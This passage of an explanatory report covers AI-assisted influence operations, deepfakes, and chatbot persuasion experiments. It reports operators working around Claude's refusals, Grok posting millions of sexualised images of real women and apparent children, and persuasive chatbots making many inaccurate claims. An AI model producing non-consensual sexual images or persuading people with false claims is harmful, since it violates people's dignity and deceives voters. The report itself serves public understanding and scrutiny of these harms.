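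The International Burke Institute was a much more elaborate operation. It presented itself as an expert community in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. It listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts as affiliates, but none of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from work published elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. These posts typically had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

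Another case suggests why so many of these campaigns failed. A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a large Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. The wording of the tweets differed, but hardly enough to explain that gap, so OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number of followers had probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

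Nimmo made the same argument in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, saying that AI helps propagandists produce and translate more material but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) had found no significant increase in any operation's audience due to OpenAI's services.

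### Borrowing a real outlet's readers

Propagandists without followers can try to get real news outlets to publish their work. In February 2026, OpenAI rated two such operations at the low end of Category Four. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentine news outlets appear to have published some of its articles.

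The other operation placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more successful operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The first used seven invented journalists to offer editors articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. Its operators appeared to be working for hire from Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says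 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators' own social media comments received few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four.

Middle East Monitor, a British news site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Another persona's post on Daily Kos, an American political site, is less impressive because it appeared in the community section, where anyone can publish without prior review.

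Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. His account is probably the best support so far for the prediction that AI would make propaganda more credible. But he was judging what would have happened without AI, and a good human editor could have given the same help at greater cost.

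The second operation was Russian, and OpenAI rated it Category Five. It ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and had an invented leader named Mia Clark. The centre's local employees did much of its research, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

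In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). The denial suggests that officials took the rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people believed it.

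The operation's widest-reaching hoax was in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. A Polish news site then reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

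AI probably had little to do with this success. A forged request to a school doesn't require a chatbot, and OpenAI told NPR that AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the operators' work. OpenAI compared the front organisation to a Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The case shows that people who use chatbots can run an effective influence operation, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot made it effective.

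### Nine cases involving Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases, along with others involving hacking, surveillance and weapons. Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale.

| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Audience found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, articles and staff contracts for a local radio station | Listeners to daily FM broadcasts; readers of local news outlets | 4 |
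| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Followers of channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting a party out of power | Viewers of several Bangladeshi video channels | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony for the United Nations and files on critics | Users of several platforms; no confirmed wider attention | 3 |
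| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little observable engagement | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | No evidence of a real audience | 2 |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts, artificial spokespeople and impersonation of an activist | Followers of the group's own media | 2 |
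| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | No real audience found | 1 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles and broadcast captions | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; an unknown number of television viewers | Unrated |

The only Category Four case wasn't really a breakout, because the operator used Claude to produce material for an audience that Russia had already paid to build. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the radio station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The four people writing for Russian state media also had an audience of this kind, and in both cases AI reduced the work of reaching it.

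The cases fit the forecast of who would run propaganda operations. LKM's network produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. The Bangladeshi operator ran an automated supply of fake news without a firm or staff, and wrote privately that "no one knows the news is fake".

The MEK case is the closest match to the prediction about new tactics. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to imitate his style, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts in Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also compiled profiles of people in Iran, including their arrest histories. The case is only in Category Two because the scale measures how far material spreads, but a private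 conversation under a false identity could be far more dangerous to someone in Iran than a widely shared article.

Claude refused some requests, but as with the campaign against Takaichi, refusals blocked particular outputs without ending the operation. In the Central African case, Claude wouldn't name real people as militants in material meant to provoke the security forces to act against them. The operator then turned to claims from anonymous sources. In Malaysia, Claude identified one document as political defamation, but the operators continued building their platform.

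### What company reports leave out

Each company sees only the activity on its own service, but many operators use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this practice as increasingly common. The person writing as Manuel Godsin also used Google's Gemini, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI, which had seen the activity on its own service.

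The operations that companies catch may be unusually careless. The Russians behind the Social Research Center used ChatGPT to write internal memos, which gave OpenAI a description of their work. Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. A more disciplined group that used a chatbot only to translate articles would leave much less evidence.

Such memos are also unreliable evidence of success. Operators have superiors and clients to impress, and NPR reports that the Russian group took credit for events it hadn't caused. The Turkish company's software recorded engagement in the millions for a senior Malaysian official's account, a figure Anthropic couldn't verify. The same software let users order artificial views, including a million requested for the prime minister.

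The published cases also can't show how often AI-assisted propaganda succeeds. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It also banned some operators before they could build an audience, so their low ratings may partly reflect the bans. Anthropic can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public sources and other companies. Outside investigators are therefore an important check. For example, VIGINUM's findings led OpenAI to lower its rating of Stop News.

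Companies also have a stake in what they report. The people behind the tariff campaign probably also spread false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data, which made OpenAI a target as well as an investigator. The other June campaign opposed the data centres that OpenAI depends on. OpenAI acknowledged that public concern about electricity prices was legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had changed anyone's opinion. It still devoted a whole report to these two unsuccessful campaigns, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have given a covert campaign for data centres the same attention.

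## What have image and video generators been used to fake?

Most propaganda written with chatbots has found few readers. Fake pictures have often reached far more people, and the first AI-made ones to fool a large audience came from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### The fakes of 2023

In March 2023, while people were waiting to see whether New York prosecutors would charge Donald Trump with a crime, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of police officers chasing Trump and wrestling him to the ground. His caption on Twitter made it clear that he had created them, but other people shared them without the caption. The pictures had about five million views within two days. Nobody knows how many viewers believed them. Fact-checkers could easily refute them because no arrest had taken place and some pictures had garbled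 lettering and misshapen limbs.

A few days later, a construction worker from the Chicago area used Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket. He posted it in online groups for AI art, where everyone understood that it was AI-generated, but it soon spread to Twitter, where many people took it for a photograph. The model Chrissy Teigen wrote that she had thought the jacket was real and hadn't given it a second thought. Journalists traced the picture to its maker and pointed out a badly formed hand around a cup. The picture probably fooled so many people because it hardly mattered whether the Pope owned such a jacket, so they had no reason to check.

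The third picture, which had more serious consequences, showed black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon. Twitter accounts spread it on 22 May 2023, including one with a paid-for blue tick and a name that suggested a connection with the news agency Bloomberg. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the story. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department said there had been no explosion. Specialists noticed that the building didn't match the Pentagon and that a fence merged with the crowd barriers, so the image was very probably AI-made. Nobody has publicly identified who made it or which tool they used.

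The Pentagon image was cruder than the image of the Pope's jacket, but it was the only one of these fakes with a measurable financial effect. It seemed to come from a news agency, and it concerned an event that was too risky for investors to ignore while they checked whether it was real.

### Fewer fakes than expected in 2024

These episodes led many people to expect widespread fakes in 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case WIRED magazine had collected of AI use in that year's elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that misrepresents a real person or event, but the 78 cases also included chatbots' wrong answers and candidates' translated speeches.

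Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently wanted to improve their material. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the other 39 cases, which were deceptive, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts to mislead people about politics.

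For each deceptive case, they also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in WIRED's collection used a hired actor and no AI. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, which found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by giving real footage a false caption, were seven times as common as AI-made ones in the US election. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a recording of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

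The best-known American case was a telephone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under rules that didn't depend on whether the call used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are convincing for a single fake, but less convincing for somebody who wants five hundred, or who wants one within ten minutes of a news event. They reply that extra fakes compete for the same limited attention, mostly from partisans who already agree with the message. That fits the record of chatbot-written propaganda but may fit local elections less well. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, warned a British parliamentary committee that voters may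 be more open-minded about candidates in smaller contests, and that fewer fact-checkers watch those contests.

In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It then counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, Europarabct reported. It found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the American presidential race, in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

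Across all these elections, the institute found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected a result. Stockwell says this is because there were few AI fakes compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who saw the fakes often already held the political views they promoted. A study of this kind wouldn't have detected a deepfake that swayed one voter in a thousand, though so small a shift wouldn't have changed the result of most elections. Technology and policy experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and new laws had also helped, in which case that year's elections are weaker evidence of what would happen without them.

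The number of known fakes depends heavily on who is counting. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 cases of deepfake disinformation in elections in 50 countries, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. But *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, collected 231 deepfakes from around the American election alone. It counted individual pictures and clips and wasn't limited to disinformation, so the totals don't directly conflict. Still, a collection of 78 cases for the whole world was clearly a small sample, probably tilted towards fakes that had made the news.

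### Campaign adverts in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending by American campaigns on AI-made adverts in the 2024 election cycle. By 11 October 2026, it had found 220 adverts made at least partly with AI, on which campaigns had spent more than $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total kept rising until the vote. The journalism institute Poynter put it at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

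The Wesleyan Media Project published its earlier counts in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, from May, and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), from September. The share of adverts without an AI disclaimer rose with each count.

| Count published | AI adverts found | Spending | From the Republican side | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 70% of adverts | 52% |
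| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |

The researchers find these adverts by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff look for AI visuals. They think the totals are too low, because a campaign can use AI without anyone noticing. Searching for disclaimers also makes labelled adverts easier to find, so the true share without a label is probably higher than the table shows.

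The $137 million is what sponsors paid to show the adverts, and does not measure how much deception they contained. It includes the full cost of showing adverts that use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. The sum is also modest by the standards of American politics. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) records $463 million of advertising for Senate candidates in two weeks, about two and a half times the $187 million that Deck gives for AI adverts over the whole cycle.

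Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI more because their voters are friendlier towards it. The counting method may exaggerate the gap, since journalists are more likely to write about a faked opponent than faked scenery. But Republican sponsors accounted for 83% of the spending in September and Democratic sponsors for 14%, and the counting method alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

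### Labels, jokes and invented words

The Wesleyan counts record whether adverts carry a disclaimer, not whether they mislead. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a realistic video of James Talarico, the Texas Democrat, calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it, and the video carried the words "AI-generated", according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Viewers who noticed the label could tell from it that a computer had made the pictures, but not whether Talarico had ever used those words.

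Other AI adverts hardly need a label, because few people are likely to mistake them for news. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January Ken Paxton, then competing with Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination in the same race, shared a video of Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. According to Paxton's post, Cornyn and Crockett had described each other as good partners in Congress, and the video made a joke of this. In California, fans of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for office, made videos of him and his opponents in scenes inspired by comic books. Pratt shared many of them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

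Fakes are harder to judge when they combine an absurd scene with a believable quotation. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made adverts mocking Talarico, according to PolitiFact. In one, a lifelike Talarico declares that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him. A later Paxton advert showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Viewers could easily recognise the crayon as a joke and still think Talarico had said something like the speech.

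Campaigns also use AI to show opponents with unpopular people. The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), noted that Republicans had shown their rivals beside Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), one advert showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Clinton, and another showed a Republican primary candidate in Florida hosting a party for Iranian leaders. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in making American elections look bad, but its figures for AI adverts match Wesleyan's.

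No federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, as Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) explained, but more than half of the states have laws restricting AI in campaign adverts.

### Fakes from foreign governments

Foreign governments that try to influence voters hide their involvement, whereas campaigns usually have to put their names to the adverts they buy. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, a China-based operation spread deepfake videos promoting hoaxes, such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president. Microsoft called it the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election (Carr and Köhler, 2024, *AI-pocalypse Now?*). People uncovered the hoaxes quickly.

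Facebook pages connected with the Russian state showed British voters xenophobic AI-made pictures in 2024, according to Stockwell. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that a Russian operation called Doppelganger imitated the websites of real newspapers and promoted some of its sites with AI-made advertisements on social media. Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the fabricated accusation against Talarico, has also used deepfakes and imitation voices against Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, and his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé. The source for this is the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate*, an AI-written summary that gives no figure for the audience.

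On the available evidence, most of the AI-made political fakes that Americans saw in 2026 probably came from American campaigns, which could buy the distribution that foreign operators lacked.

### War and disaster

Fakes of wars and disasters can reach a huge audience without advertising. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the BBC's verification team examined AI-made videos of Iranian missiles and ruined Israeli targets, along with older kinds of fakes, such as flight simulator clips presented as combat footage. The three most-viewed fakes it found had more than 100 million views in total. One person can account for many views, and not everyone who watches a video believes it, but almost none of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed came close to this number.

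In the first hours of a war or a storm, many people look for pictures and few real ones exist, a shortage similar to the data voids that mislead chatbots. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the news agency AFP found dozens of AI-made videos of the storm on social media, many with the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A Jamaican minister asked residents to rely on official channels. Fake flood videos are dangerous because somebody may choose an evacuation route based on them, though there is no well-documented case of a death caused this way.

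In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and AI-made pictures of him in custody appeared within hours. NewsGuard, the company that audits chatbots for false claims, identified seven fabricated or misrepresented photographs and videos of the operation. Together they had more than 14 million views on X in under two days. Some were real footage of other events. As in the 2024 elections, AI added to an already plentiful supply of fakes.

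### Sexual images and the Grok episode

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost doesn't apply to sexual deepfakes, which they explicitly exclude. Few people would pay a photo editor several hundred dollars to make a fake nude of a colleague, but many more will do it if it is free and takes a few seconds. A fake can also do harm without convincing anyone. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians in 2024, many of whom said it had distressed them, and warns that such attacks could discourage women from standing for office.

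In late December 2025, people on X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, often posted the altered picture publicly in the same conversation, where the woman, her followers and anyone who wanted to copy the request could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is based on roughly a hundred pictures in the sample, so random error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group's definition of "sexualised" included underwear and swimwear. It also didn't see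 the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people who hadn't agreed to them. The *New York Times* separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if only one in ten of those involved a real woman's photograph without her consent, that would be 180,000 images.

Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission followed with its own investigation on 26 January.

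xAI first limited image-making through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which a British government spokesperson called insulting to victims because it turned the feature into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. It also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Reporters could still get some of them from Grok's separate app afterwards.

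In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, already made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act also gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a complaints system and requires them to remove a reported image within 48 hours.

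The Grok episode fell between those dates, when publishing the images was already a crime but the removal rule didn't yet apply. Even with both rules in force, the Act probably wouldn't have covered many of the bikini pictures, because it applies only to nudity and sexual acts. It also relies on victims to find and report each image after publication, which is slow when a system can produce thousands in an hour.

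### When real footage is called fake

Convincing fakes also give people an excuse to deny real evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2018. As the public learns that anyone can fake a video, someone caught on a real video can more plausibly claim that it is AI-generated.

In September 2025, Trump gave an unusually clear example of dismissing real footage as AI-generated. A video had circulated of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House, and an official had already told *Time* magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. When reporters asked Trump about the video, he said it was probably AI-generated. The stakes were low, but he added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

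Suspicion of AI fakes can also harm innocent people. During the 2024 British election, social media users decided that a real Reform UK candidate didn't exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He received online abuse, according to Stockwell, who partly blames exaggerated talk about the threat of AI.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched a video of it, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. This false claim increased support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, even those who opposed the politician, and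 it worked better than apologising or keeping quiet. It made little difference to participants who had watched a video.

The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, either. That is some evidence against Ridout's fear that voters will stop believing anything, though a single claim in a survey is much less exposure than years of fakes. The result for video is also becoming outdated, because the researchers collected their data before most people had seen a convincing AI-made video, when "that video is fake" was a far less plausible excuse.

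## Does AI-made content change what people believe?

Debates about AI and belief often conflate three questions: whether people can tell AI-made content from real content, whether it persuades them, and whether it reaches enough of the right people to matter. The answers can differ. The AI-made picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket fooled many people without changing any important belief, while a chatbot can persuade people who know it is a machine.

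### Telling real from fake

People are bad at recognising AI-made content. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers in 2024 and found that participants told real from fake about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference could have been due to chance, and generators have improved since. Even Simon, Altay and Mercier, who argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation are overblown, accept that people can find AI output indistinguishable from human work.

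This weakness matters most when the lie is about where something came from, as with a faked recording of a candidate. It matters much less for arguments, since participants in the largest experiments on political persuasion changed their opinions even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

People also struggle to tell true claims from false ones, which would be a more useful skill. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". Their ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). Participants also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate.

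### What one conversation can do

Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and Britain's AI Security Institute, has led several of the biggest persuasion experiments. The first major set appeared in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, they left people 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

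Giving the models personal information about participants increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point, even though many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to someone's personality. Telling the models to pack the conversation with facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a simple instruction to be persuasive. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The researchers also made a small open-weight model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by using a second model to pick its most convincing replies, so persuasive AI isn't confined to the big companies' products.

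The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were mostly accurate, but when the newer version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model asked for endless facts eventually runs out of good ones. With the most persuasive combination of settings, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six to seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

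People seem to be persuaded by the number of claims a chatbot makes, whether or not the claims are true. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A persuasive chatbot can therefore misinform people even if its operator never asked it to lie.

### Against champion debaters

The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, text conversations with the debaters shifted people's views by about 8 points, while conversations with AI shifted them by about 14. None of the 275 human persuaders assessed individually did reliably better than the AI average.

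The difference was probably due to speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that the AI's advantage would shrink in a spoken debate, where it could not deliver its replies as quickly, but the study tested only text.

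Researchers disagree about whether a conversation with AI is much more persuasive than a single written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 British experiments also found little benefit from tailoring, but a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The British result is probably more reliable because the sample was unusually large, at least for conversations as dense with claims as the ones tested.

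Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers questioned people again five to ten months after the contest with the debaters. They found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. It is surprising that one chat still shifted people by about two points after so long, and politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain it.

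### What a few points mean

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before real elections, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. The American part had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). About two months before the 2024 presidential election, participants discussed the candidates with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025).

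The shifts were much larger elsewhere, at about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The largest was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. One likely explanation is that undecided people are easier to persuade, and few Americans in 2024 were still forming an opinion of Trump.

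A shift of 3.9 points is a change in how strongly people lean towards a candidate, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 on the scale still firmly supports the other candidate. If 100 voters all move four points, the number who switch sides depends on how many started just short of the midpoint, which could be five or 40. Similarly, the most persuasive settings in the 2025 British experiments moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points along the agreement scale, which doesn't mean that a quarter of the electorate changed their minds.

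Rand said that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Lisa Argyle, who studies AI persuasion and wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own candidate.

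Even the one-in-25 effect, which would be huge across a whole electorate, applies only to the people in the experiment. The researchers recruited people who agreed to sit through a political conversation, gave them only one side of the argument and asked for their opinion minutes later. Real voters can close the window, and they hear from the other side too. Suppose that one voter in 200 had such a conversation during a campaign and that one in 25 of those changed their vote. That would change one vote in 5,000, enough to decide only an extremely close race, and the net change would be smaller if the effect faded or the other campaign used its own chatbot.

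### From opinions to actions

Changing an answer on a survey takes almost no effort, so survey results left it unclear whether AI could get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something non-political. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation, which took about seven minutes on average, increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

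The versions of the AI that were best at changing opinions weren't the best at collecting signatures, and the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. Packing the conversation with information was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. This matters for elections because campaigns work hard to get their own supporters to vote, and an experiment that measures only opinions would largely miss that use of AI.

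Signing a petition is easy, though, and the effect on behaviour may not last. In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

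### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can reduce belief in misinformation. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory with evidence. Average belief in the chosen theory fell by about a fifth, and the reduction was still there two months later. The result was striking because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence therefore couldn't change them.

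Later trials support it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.45 would move someone in the middle of the group past about a sixth of its members. According to Waldron, another experiment by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues found that the arguments worked even when people thought they came from a human expert. The effect therefore seems to have come mostly from the arguments rather than from any special trust in machines.

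Corrections given in advance have had smaller effects. A team led from the California Institute of Technology tested "prebunking", or warning people about a false claim before they meet it, on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026). Some voters received AI-written warnings about rumours of non-citizens voting or of dead people on the voter rolls, either as an article or through a chatbot. Others received AI-written material on a different election topic. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

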